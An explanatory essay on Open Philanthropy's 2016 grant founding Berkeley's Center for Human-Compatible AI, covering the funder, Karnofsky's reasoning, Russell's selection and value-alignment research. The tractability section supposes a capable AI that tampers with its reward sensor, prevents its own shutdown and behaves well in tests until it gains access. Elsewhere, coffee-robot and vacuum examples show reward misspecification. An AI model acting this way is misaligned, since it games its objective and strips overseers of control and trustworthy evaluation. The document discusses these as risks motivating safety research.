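# Open Philanthropy's 2016 Grant to Found Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

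## The grant, the funder and the professor

In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project (Open Philanthropy) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 to the University of California, Berkeley. Open Philanthropy was an American organization that chose grants mainly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The money would start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and support it for five years. CHAI's subject was AI safety, research meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm.

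Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, which Berkeley staff reviewed before it was published. It lists the month of the award but not the day. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) posted its own notice of the grant on August 29.

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, funded it. Good Ventures lists the grant in its portfolio for that month, alongside $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. How the money reached Berkeley is less clear. The foundation's 2016 tax return, republished on the website Siviq under *Good Ventures*, lists thirteen grants, none of them to Berkeley. By far the largest was $57 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for a fund in Open Philanthropy's name. The Berkeley money probably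 went through that fund, though one entity's tax return for one year isn't enough to confirm it.

### Open Philanthropy in 2016

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the grant as Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field so far and called the funder "kind of a confusing entity," which was fair given its history. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with good evidence that they help the global poor. GiveWell and Good Ventures had been working together on a wider search for places to give, under the name GiveWell Labs, and in August 2014 they renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2014) wrote that the partners wanted a name that belonged to neither of them, and that the work was turning into something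 very different from GiveWell's. "Open" meant that the project would consider many possible causes and that it would publish its reasoning, as it did on its page about the Berkeley grant.

At that stage, Karnofsky wrote, the project was "only a brand", and everyone who worked on it was formally on the staff of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Good Ventures, a family foundation. The project was still a partnership between the two when its staff chose CHAI. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), ten months after the Berkeley grant.

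GiveWell and Open Philanthropy both have close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how money or working time can do the most good. Its members compare whole causes as well as charities, asking how much is at stake, how little others are spending and how much additional money would help. These comparisons led some of them to shift their focus from malaria to the risks of AI.

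On November 18, 2025, the organization changed its name again, to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) gave its wish to advise many more donors as a main reason. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion, and the Berkeley grant is about a seventh of one percent of that total. The grant was a much larger share of the organization's giving in 2016, when the organization was much smaller.

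### Russell and the founding team

Stuart Russell was Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering at Berkeley. Most computer scientists knew him as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading textbook in the field, which is used at more than 1,500 universities according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He had also become one of the few senior people in AI to argue in public that very capable systems could be dangerous, and his standing among colleagues mattered a lot to the funder. Russell and the funder already knew each other. GiveWell published notes of a conversation with him dated February 28, 2014, two and a half years before the grant. Russell also sat on the science advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had already funded some of his research. Conn's *New Center for Human-Compatible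 AI* (2016), published two days after the launch, includes a statement he gave the institute, in which he said that the work was at a very early stage and that he hoped to find good PhD students and postdocs and start training them.

Seven other professors joined him:

- at Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science, and Tom Griffiths in psychology and cognitive science;
- at Cornell, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, both in computer science;
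- at the University of Michigan, Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, also both in computer science.

Open Philanthropy described the seven as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" without saying who held which role, so it is unclear from the launch documents how much time any of them meant to give. Griffiths was the only psychologist among them, but his inclusion makes more sense given what the center proposed to study.

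### What the center proposed to study

A programmer might give an office coffee robot the reasonable goal of putting a full cup on every desk by eight. A robot that pursues this goal well will fill the cups of people who are on vacation, and if the milk runs out it may take a neighbor's. The robot has done exactly what the programmer wrote, but the written goal left out most of what the people in the office care about.

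With a coffee robot, the damage is some wasted milk. Open Philanthropy worried about the same gap between the goal someone writes down and what people actually want, but in far more capable systems. Its 2015 review of the cause, still online as Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes the danger that a very intelligent system might understand people perfectly well and still pursue, very effectively, a flawed goal that someone had programmed into it. Value alignment is the attempt to close this gap by making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

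In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the goal down as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the algorithm searches by trial and error for the behavior with the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer doesn't write the goal down. The algorithm observes a person's behavior and searches for a reward function under which that behavior would make sense. If the people in an office walk to the coffee machine at eight every morning but never on vacation days, the algorithm can give a high score to coffee at eight for people who are present, without anyone having to think of the exception in advance.

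Inferring a reward function from behavior has its own problems, even in the coffee case. Many reward functions fit the same behavior. A person who goes to the coffee machine each morning may like coffee, or may like chatting with people there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes two more flaws that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors pointed out in 2016. A robot that adopts the inferred reward function as its own will learn to drink coffee when it should be making coffee for someone else. The usual method also assumes that the person being watched acts efficiently, but a robot can learn much more from someone who slows down to show it how to make coffee than from someone who makes it as quickly as possible.

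*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to deal with both flaws. It models the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, set by the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start. The robot therefore gains nothing from drinking the coffee itself. It is rewarded when the person gets what the person values, and since it doesn't know at first what that is, playing well includes finding out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a human who behaves as if alone does not, in general, play optimally, and that the best joint strategies can include teaching by the human and active learning by the robot. They also showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a known type of planning problem, in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing the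 full state of the world. Solving such problems exactly usually takes a lot of computation, and the paper also gives an approximate algorithm.

Three of the four authors, Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, were among CHAI's founders. The paper set out the group's central idea and came out in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy made the grant.

Open Philanthropy's list of topics that the center "may focus on" starts from this idea and goes well beyond it. One topic was learning values from several sources at once, such as text and video, whereas the coffee robot has only what it can see in the office. Another was how to handle goals that depend on terms a machine can only partly observe or define, such as "health" and "death". The center might also study the structure of human values, including the implications of people being inconsistent and having limited time to think. A psychologist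 can help with this, because an algorithm that infers goals from behavior will treat every mistake as a preference unless it accounts for how people fall short of their goals. The last topic was conceptual and covered what an ideal system of values would look like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable over long periods.

The focus on values in all four topics was a choice. In the 2015 review, Open Philanthropy had listed five research areas suggested as promising by its scientific advisors Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's AI lab in Silicon Valley, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford. Learning values was one of the five. The other four were systems that can detect when they are likely to be wrong, systems whose decisions people can follow, systems that keep working when conditions change, and better user interfaces. None of those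 four appears among CHAI's proposed topics, though that list was worded with "may" and did not bind anyone.

### How small the field was

The 2015 review also has a table of the five organizations then working on risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI, had taken in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studies humanity's long-term prospects, had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. The other three were too new to have figures: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, which was about to give out $10 million from Elon Musk. Coefficient Giving added that very little of the existing work came from people with real expertise in machine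 learning.

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post published by AI Impacts in February 2017, estimated spending across the whole field at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. These are rough numbers. The 2014 figure, meant to cover MIRI and FHI together, is lower than the sum of the two figures in Open Philanthropy's table, perhaps because the post counted only each organization's AI safety work and used MIRI's spending, while the table gives its income. The industry estimate is a guess at researchers' time multiplied by $300,000 per person. The post also left out university work on subjects such as software verification that might turn out to matter for safety but was done for other reasons.

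According to the post, MIRI was the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came next, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined.

The $5,555,550 grant was more than the entire field's estimated spending in 2014 and 2015 combined. Spread evenly over five years, it came to $1.1 million a year, about what MIRI and FHI had each been spending. A single grant could thus add a third organization of the same size, in one of the world's leading computer science departments.

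### The decisions

Open Philanthropy described its process in two sentences. It had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work, and after deciding earlier in 2016 to make AI risk a major priority for the year, it began to discuss a new center with him in concrete terms. The real order was therefore less tidy than a list makes it look, since the funder was talking to Russell well before it had settled on the cause. Still, each step could have gone another way, and each could go wrong in its own way, so they are easier to judge one at a time:

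1. **The cause and the route.** Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to spend on AI safety at all, when it thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, and whether universities were a good place to spend.
2. **The person.** In a field this small there were few candidates, and a senior academic brings a reputation along with a set of research tastes.
3. **The form.** The money could start a new center, or it could go out as separate grants for particular projects, as the Future of Life Institute was doing with Musk's gift.
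4. **The amount and the term.** Russell could name a budget, but the funder had to choose how much of it to cover, for how many years, and whether to wait for other donors.
5. **The forecast and the renewals.** Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance what it expected to see after two years, and would later have to decide what to do when the five years ran out.

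## Choosing AI safety as a cause and universities as a route

In early 2015, Open Philanthropy's first aim among global catastrophic risks (threats that could cause disaster worldwide) was to hire someone for biosecurity. AI was still a second priority, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. That March, the Future of Life Institute's *Assorted Sunday Links #2* (2015) reported that Open Philanthropy also wanted to be close to making a "big bet" within six months, meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million.

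Over the next few months the staff put a lot of time into a $1.2 million contribution to the Future of Life Institute's research grants, which Musk mostly funded. By September they had made further investigation of AI a top priority and said they would consider a full-time hire for it, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). They tried out Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and then made him the program officer for AI. At the end of April 2016, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* named AI a major priority for the year.

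### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky's opinion mattered because Open Philanthropy then required both his and Cari Tuna's approval for every grant. He had been skeptical about AI risk for years, and he described how he changed his mind in a September 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, he met people who told him about MIRI and the value alignment problem. He found the subject fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but he didn't feel qualified to judge it. Instead he relied on the rule of thumb that an important subject usually has experts, and that if they aren't worried, they probably have good reasons.

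He also had a guess about the reasons. MIRI seemed to assume that future AI systems would be agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. Karnofsky thought they might be tools, more like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI that made this argument and also cited the organization's lack of impressive endorsements and achievements.

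In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He skimmed *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of very capable AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, before it came out, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. The book got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. None of the criticisms Karnofsky saw persuaded him, and no AI researcher he came across used his own argument about tools. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist.

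Most of this evidence is about people rather than AI. Karnofsky had taken the experts' silence as a sign that the worry was mistaken, but he learned that they mostly hadn't thought about it. That removes an objection, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Another of his reasons did concern the technology. He came to think that in reinforcement learning it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reaches its decisions. Both points directly weakened his old argument.

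Karnofsky also became more positive about effective altruists, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. He counted his changing social circle as a minor factor. Outsiders have no good way to check that, and it's hard to be sure of such things about oneself. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, the short version of the essay, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his shift from skeptic to advocate was a major reason Open Philanthropy had taken up the cause. He published it on September 6, about a week after CHAI announced its grant.

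### The three tests

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether more work would help). In May 2016, Karnofsky rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and "reasonable" on tractability. His case is still online at Coefficient Giving.

The importance of AI safety as a cause depends on the prospect of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Without this view,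 he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

Karnofsky admitted that he had little support for the number. The best survey he could find had asked researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For a 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave this little weight because respondents mostly answer such surveys off the cuff and may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He relied more on long discussions with three machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah. All three were close friends and fairly early in their careers, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. People outside those conversations can't check how he reached the estimate. It is also very hard to refute, because even if a 10% chance is right, transformative AI probably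 won't arrive by 2036.

The 10% is also only the chance that transformative AI arrives. Karnofsky worried about misuse, for example by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a flawed goal. He thought that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall and put no figure on it. His argument therefore depends mostly on the size of the stakes. He judged them so much higher than in any of Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they more than made up for the large chance that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in time to matter. A reader who thinks that engineers will prevent catastrophic accidents fairly easily could accept the 10% and still give accident risk a much lower priority.

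In 2015, just as he was coming around to AI risk as a cause, Karnofsky wondered whether it was still neglected. The success of *Superintelligence* and Musk's gift might have meant that plenty of people were now working on it. After Dewey surveyed the field, Karnofsky decided that it was still neglected. Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale. AI Impacts later estimated that the whole field spent about $3 million in 2015, which supports his view. But the estimate only covers spending that year, and well-funded companies could expand their safety work quickly if they wanted to.

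Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away, and by then the methods could be so different that research from 2016 would be useless. But he cared most about the case where transformative AI came within 20 years, and then it was more likely to resemble the systems people were already building. He had also heard about enough concrete technical problems to believe there was work to do. For example, DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by rewarding it for a higher score. A far more capable system, trained in a similar way but acting in the real world, might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set it permanently to the maximum and then stop people from switching it off. It might behave well in every test until it had enough knowledge and access to do this.

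Karnofsky also argued that even if the research turned out to be useless, it could increase the number of technically skilled people thinking about the risks. This is a reasonable argument for field-building, which means funding people and institutions so that a subject grows. But it makes failure harder to recognize, since a funder can nearly always point to people who have entered the field. Karnofsky did add that the plan would work best if those people were doing good and plausibly useful work.

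### Hits-based giving and staff time

On April 4, 2016, a month before its case for AI, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's explanation of why it might fund causes with such long odds. He called the approach hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants may achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. In his example, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One of Karnofsky's historical models was the Rockefeller Foundation, whose support for agricultural research helped start the Green Revolution, the large rise in crop yields in poor countries.

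A funder of this kind doesn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because a cause with both usually has funding already. Karnofsky accepted that such a funder will often look overconfident and badly informed, and runs a real risk of being so. The obvious gap in the argument is how often such grants succeed. In December 2016, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. In the funder's current account of the approach, *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving warns that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It describes three of its own successes there, in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, but none in AI safety.

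CHAI was an odd candidate for a hit. Its cause was unconventional, but a famous textbook author at a leading university is a very conventional grantee, and Karnofsky advised against funding things that suited other funders. Open Philanthropy's staff considered this, writing on the grant page that they knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial money in the near future.

Open Philanthropy was short of staff time rather than money. Its team had roughly doubled in a year, and managers had little time to train more people. Karnofsky said that Dewey would work on AI full-time and that he and Beckstead would each spend a lot of time on it, which left them less for choosing other causes and improving how the organization compared grants. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million each in biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set no target for AI and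 said that the year's grants in that area might not add up to much. There were few "shovel-ready" opportunities, meaning ones that the staff could investigate quickly.

This probably made a university center more attractive. Open Philanthropy had to make only one large decision, about a professor it already knew, and he and his colleagues would choose the students and projects for the next five years. But Open Philanthropy would have less say in how the money was spent.

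### Why mainstream researchers, and why universities

Karnofsky's May case also includes the argument for working through mainstream AI researchers. It has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

Karnofsky wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles in thinking through the risks, because he thought they could best judge which technical problems were tractable and whose work was impressive. Open Philanthropy would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's grant program if its own nontechnical staff had had to pick the recipients. But this reliance on leading researchers is in tension with his September essay, which said that no academic field held the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom or certain staff at MIRI, while successful machine-learning researchers often hadn't had the time.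 If so, a researcher's eminence is good evidence that they can solve a technical problem and weaker evidence that they will pick one that matters for safety. The two positions are compatible if the grantee knows both machine learning and the safety issues, but very few people did in 2016.

Karnofsky also thought that the AI field gave its leading people little incentive to work on the risks. His friends' reports of colleagues who feared looking unserious support this. So do Open Philanthropy's 25 conversations with researchers that spring, most of whom hadn't spent much time on the question. But many strong academics applied when the Future of Life Institute offered money, which suggests that the interest already existed and a grant could bring it out.

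The best-documented premise is that the existing safety groups had little overlap with people experienced in mainstream AI, which Open Philanthropy had also found in its 2015 review. A university center is one remedy, but a funder could also pay the safety groups to hire machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI, one of those groups, in the same month as CHAI.

Karnofsky's last premise was that a funder could make people take the whole subject less seriously if it pushed particular lines of research without the advice and support of leading researchers. He gave no example of this happening, but it is plausible and fits what he had heard about researchers' reluctance to talk. The concern is a reason to prefer a respected grantee, even over one who has thought about the risks of AI for longer.

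The four premises are reasons to favor mainstream researchers, but not universities in particular. Many leading researchers worked for companies, and Karnofsky's own list of ways to support technical work included workshops, open calls for proposals and grants to individuals as well as academic centers. The grant page gives the reasons for funding a center. Staff expected it to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career on it. They also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. The sums probably mattered too. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion, as Karnofsky noted. A few million dollars would have made little difference to such companies, but it could pay for a whole research group at Berkeley. The plan would have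 failed if CHAI's papers had circulated mostly among people who were already worried about AI.

### The published reservations

Karnofsky listed his doubts at the end of the May case. One was about his estimate for transformative AI, which he called highly debatable, and no choice of grantee could make it more certain.

Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to exaggerated media stories and then to premature regulation, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive at that stage. He worried in particular that people paid to think about misuse would try to attract attention to it. A university grant helps with this because professors who publish technical papers have less reason to seek attention. But Russell was already warning about AI in public, and the grant itself got press coverage.

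Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. At Berkeley, CHAI's researchers would have to convince colleagues and reviewers who had no particular reason to agree with Open Philanthropy. This is a useful long-run check on the research, but it came too late to check the decision to fund it. Russell's agreement with Bostrom had helped change Karnofsky's mind, so Open Philanthropy was funding someone who already shared its concern.

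The work might also be futile, because the technology was so far off and so poorly understood. Funding a university reduces this risk a little, because it trains people, who can learn new methods when their old results go out of date. But a PhD takes about five years, which is fine if transformative AI is 20 years away and not much help if it is five. Karnofsky also thought that catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make early work look like a waste. In that case, CHAI could at least help establish this sooner, and funders could turn to misuse.

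A university grant did least to address the possibility that others would make the work unnecessary. Several well-funded AI companies had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and Karnofsky accepted that they and other researchers might pursue every relevant angle. The staff found that CHAI had no other likely funder, but a company could still do the same research without funding Berkeley. If that happened, the grant could make little difference even if all of CHAI's papers were good.

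## Choosing Stuart Russell

Open Philanthropy said on its grant page that it believed Russell was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and particularly the risks it cared about most, "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware." It also saw him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Open Philanthropy never published a list of what it wanted in a leader, but these two statements come close.

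So Open Philanthropy wanted a senior professor who had standing in mainstream AI and was concerned about the right risks. A senior professor can take on PhD students, hire postdocs and persuade colleagues to join. Standing mattered because researchers were afraid of looking unserious, and a student who works for the author of the standard AI textbook has less to fear. Concern about the right risks mattered because Open Philanthropy would have little say once it had made the grant, and a professor who mainly wanted to build better robots could have spent the money on that.

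The claim about Russell only compares him with other professors, few of whom had spent much time on the risks. He could have been the most focused professor of his rank and still have spent most of his week on other things.

The person also mattered more here than in an ordinary research grant. In May, Karnofsky argued on the Coefficient Giving site that building a field requires a willingness to support groups largely for their leadership and mission rather than their immediate plans for impact. Open Philanthropy already favored this approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy.

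### Russell's standing by 2016

Russell, who is British, studied physics at Oxford, took a PhD in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty. The first edition of his textbook, written with Peter Norvig, came out in 1995. That year he also shared the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35. He became a fellow of three large scientific societies and held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. The count of 1,500 universities using the textbook dates from after 2016. Carnegie Corporation's *Stuart Russell*, a note on his 2019 fellowship, gives 1,375 universities in 119 countries, so the number in 2016 was probably a little lower.

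Russell earned all of this for work on AI in general, but there is separate evidence that he cared about safety. He published on inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and again, with Andrew Ng, in 2000, long before anyone was paying for research on value alignment. His textbook has a section on the ethics and risks of AI. In 2014 he wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning against complacency about superintelligent machines.

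Russell also answered critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an online discussion that year. He wrote that one didn't need proof that AI would end the world, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility." He said many critics were attacking weak versions of the argument, such as conscious machines with hostile emotions, and ignoring the danger of a badly specified objective. Coefficient Giving agreed with him about the critics in its 2015 review. His standard of proof is very low, and a funder that applied it to every possible catastrophe would soon run out of money. But it is enough to justify some research, which is how Russell used it.

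His largest effort to bring colleagues along came out of the Puerto Rico conference in early 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research program that had first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. It was also the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Much of the paper is about jobs, the law on self-driving cars and other near-term subjects. The technical part has four headings:

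- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that those requirements are the right ones;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem of validity. If its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Its goal should have been a clean floor. Russell and his co-authors suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one possible way to avoid this problem in very capable systems. They compared a modest research budget to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

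The signatures are weaker evidence of concern about losing control of advanced AI than their number suggests, because a person could sign out of interest in self-driving cars. Coefficient Giving admitted in its review that it didn't know how many signatories meant to support research on that problem. It argued that this hardly mattered, because the problem deserved attention if they did, and if they didn't, experts were signing without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern. Since the argument reaches the same conclusion either way, the letter doesn't support it. The letter does show that Russell could put the subject in front of thousands of people without damaging his reputation.

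### Dewey's tie to Russell

The paper's second author, Daniel Dewey, worked on it while at the Future of Humanity Institute and had joined Open Philanthropy by the time of the CHAI grant. Dewey (2017) described himself in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* as in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI program.

In May 2016 Karnofsky disclosed Dewey's earlier roles at safety organizations, including one as a research associate at MIRI. He presented them as an advantage because they showed how well connected the staff were, and he didn't mention Dewey's paper with Russell. Open Philanthropy named no investigator and disclosed no ties on the CHAI grant page. It later named Dewey as the investigator of a $17,000 grant to publicize Russell's 2019 book.

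The paper carries both names, so none of this was secret. In such a small field, a program officer who had never worked with any of the leading candidates would probably have known too little to judge them. But outsiders can't tell how much the funder relied on Dewey's opinion of his co-author, and one more sentence on the grant page would have helped clarify this.

### What Russell told GiveWell in 2014

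The funder was interested in Russell before Dewey arrived. In February 2014 Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, and Jacob Steinhardt, the PhD student who advised it, asked Russell about the social effects of AI. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is a summary rather than a transcript.

Russell expected the effects of AI to be large and probably good on balance, with a very wide range of possible outcomes. Companies could earn billions from small improvements, so he thought a race was likely, as with nuclear weapons, and that regulators might struggle to keep up. More reassuringly, he thought advanced AI would probably be much easier to police than engineered pathogens, because building it would take serious infrastructure and expertise.

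Russell had several explanations for his colleagues' lack of interest in AI's long-term risks. They associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked strong technical credentials. Many were deeply invested in the benefits of AI and sometimes took warnings as a technophobic attack. Working on distant risks also took time from current projects, and the field was large and fragmented, with no international body to set standards. In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most people in AI didn't want to focus on its long-term impact.

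Russell explained why teaching a machine by reward doesn't avoid having to write down a goal, since someone still has to define when the machine gets the reward. He also separated agents, which make decisions, from theorem-provers, which only check whether statements are true. A very intelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but mostly through what people chose to do with its answers. Karnofsky had used a similar distinction to cast doubt on MIRI's concerns, while Russell treated the two as different degrees of danger.

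Russell thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no technical framework to work in. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen of them. He expected that publishing a framework and getting some useful results would then take a few years. After that, government agencies might fund a full program, but he thought they were unlikely to do so earlier. He recommended four people for GiveWell to talk to, including Bostrom and Bart Selman, who joined CHAI two years later.

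The notes contain no request for a center. Russell's plan needed only a little money at the start, and the large sums were to come from government once there were results to show. Open Philanthropy provided five years of funding much sooner than that, but by then Russell had the research priorities and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which was at least a candidate for the missing framework.

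### Two other professors

Open Philanthropy didn't say whether it considered anyone else. GiveWell spoke to two other senior professors in 2014, and the notes give some idea of what Open Philanthropy might have found elsewhere. But GiveWell wasn't interviewing them for a job, and three conversations are too few to generalize from.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had won the Computers and Thought Award before Russell did. When GiveWell asked him about extremely intelligent systems, it cited Russell's textbook as an example of the concern. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought computer viruses and privacy trade-offs were more serious concerns, and that advanced AI probably wouldn't be a significant one for the next 20 to 40 years. One of his reasons was that criminals gain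 from better viruses, while researchers have little to gain from an AI that threatens society.

Russell had also argued from incentives but reached the opposite conclusion. Both could be right about the incentives, since companies may be eager to build more capable systems without wanting to build dangerous ones. The important question is whether a capable system can become dangerous without anyone intending it. Mitchell could imagine this only in the very long run, though he did think researchers should give it at least a little thought.

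Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University is the more interesting alternative. He told GiveWell that he saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, although he didn't rule it out. He said that most intelligent systems run into memory limits, and that a personal assistant program he had worked on in the 2000s could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he is more worried about crime, such as malware that imitates a bank's customers.

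But Dietterich was already doing safety research. He worked on "competence modeling", giving a machine a model of what it can and can't do so that it can avoid situations too complex for it. He also said that research grants would probably attract more academics to safety, though funders might find the proposals hard to judge. His work is close to one of the areas missing from CHAI's proposed topics, systems that can detect when they are likely to be wrong.

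A center under Dietterich would probably have had a different agenda, though not obviously a worse one. It would have been less likely to train students to think about very capable systems with flawed goals. Open Philanthropy's preference for Russell depended on its view that such systems posed the most important risk, which Karnofsky himself called highly debatable.

### MIRI and the specialist groups

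The other option was to skip senior academics and fund people already working full-time on the risks. Open Philanthropy did some of this too, giving $100,000 to the Future of Life Institute, with some reservations about its plans, and $500,000 to MIRI.

MIRI's strengths were nearly the opposite of Russell's. It started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years publicizing the dangers of AI before it turned to technical research in 2013. Most of that research was part of an agenda called Agent Foundations, on how an ideally reliable reasoner would work. One research problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

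Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research with unusual care. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four technical advisors, including Amodei and Steinhardt, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Everyone involved on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day.

Reviewers mostly found MIRI's results technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Overall, the advisors thought the output matched what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not the work was good,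 and Open Philanthropy conceded that it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge. Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against it, but thought $500,000 was better than nothing because its own assessment could be wrong and MIRI might attract technical people who wouldn't otherwise work on the risks. MIRI had also described the value alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and said it would help double the research team again.

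Russell seemed to offer some of what Open Philanthropy found lacking in MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It also worried that almost nobody at MIRI had hands-on machine learning experience. Russell had a good reputation and colleagues who built learning systems.

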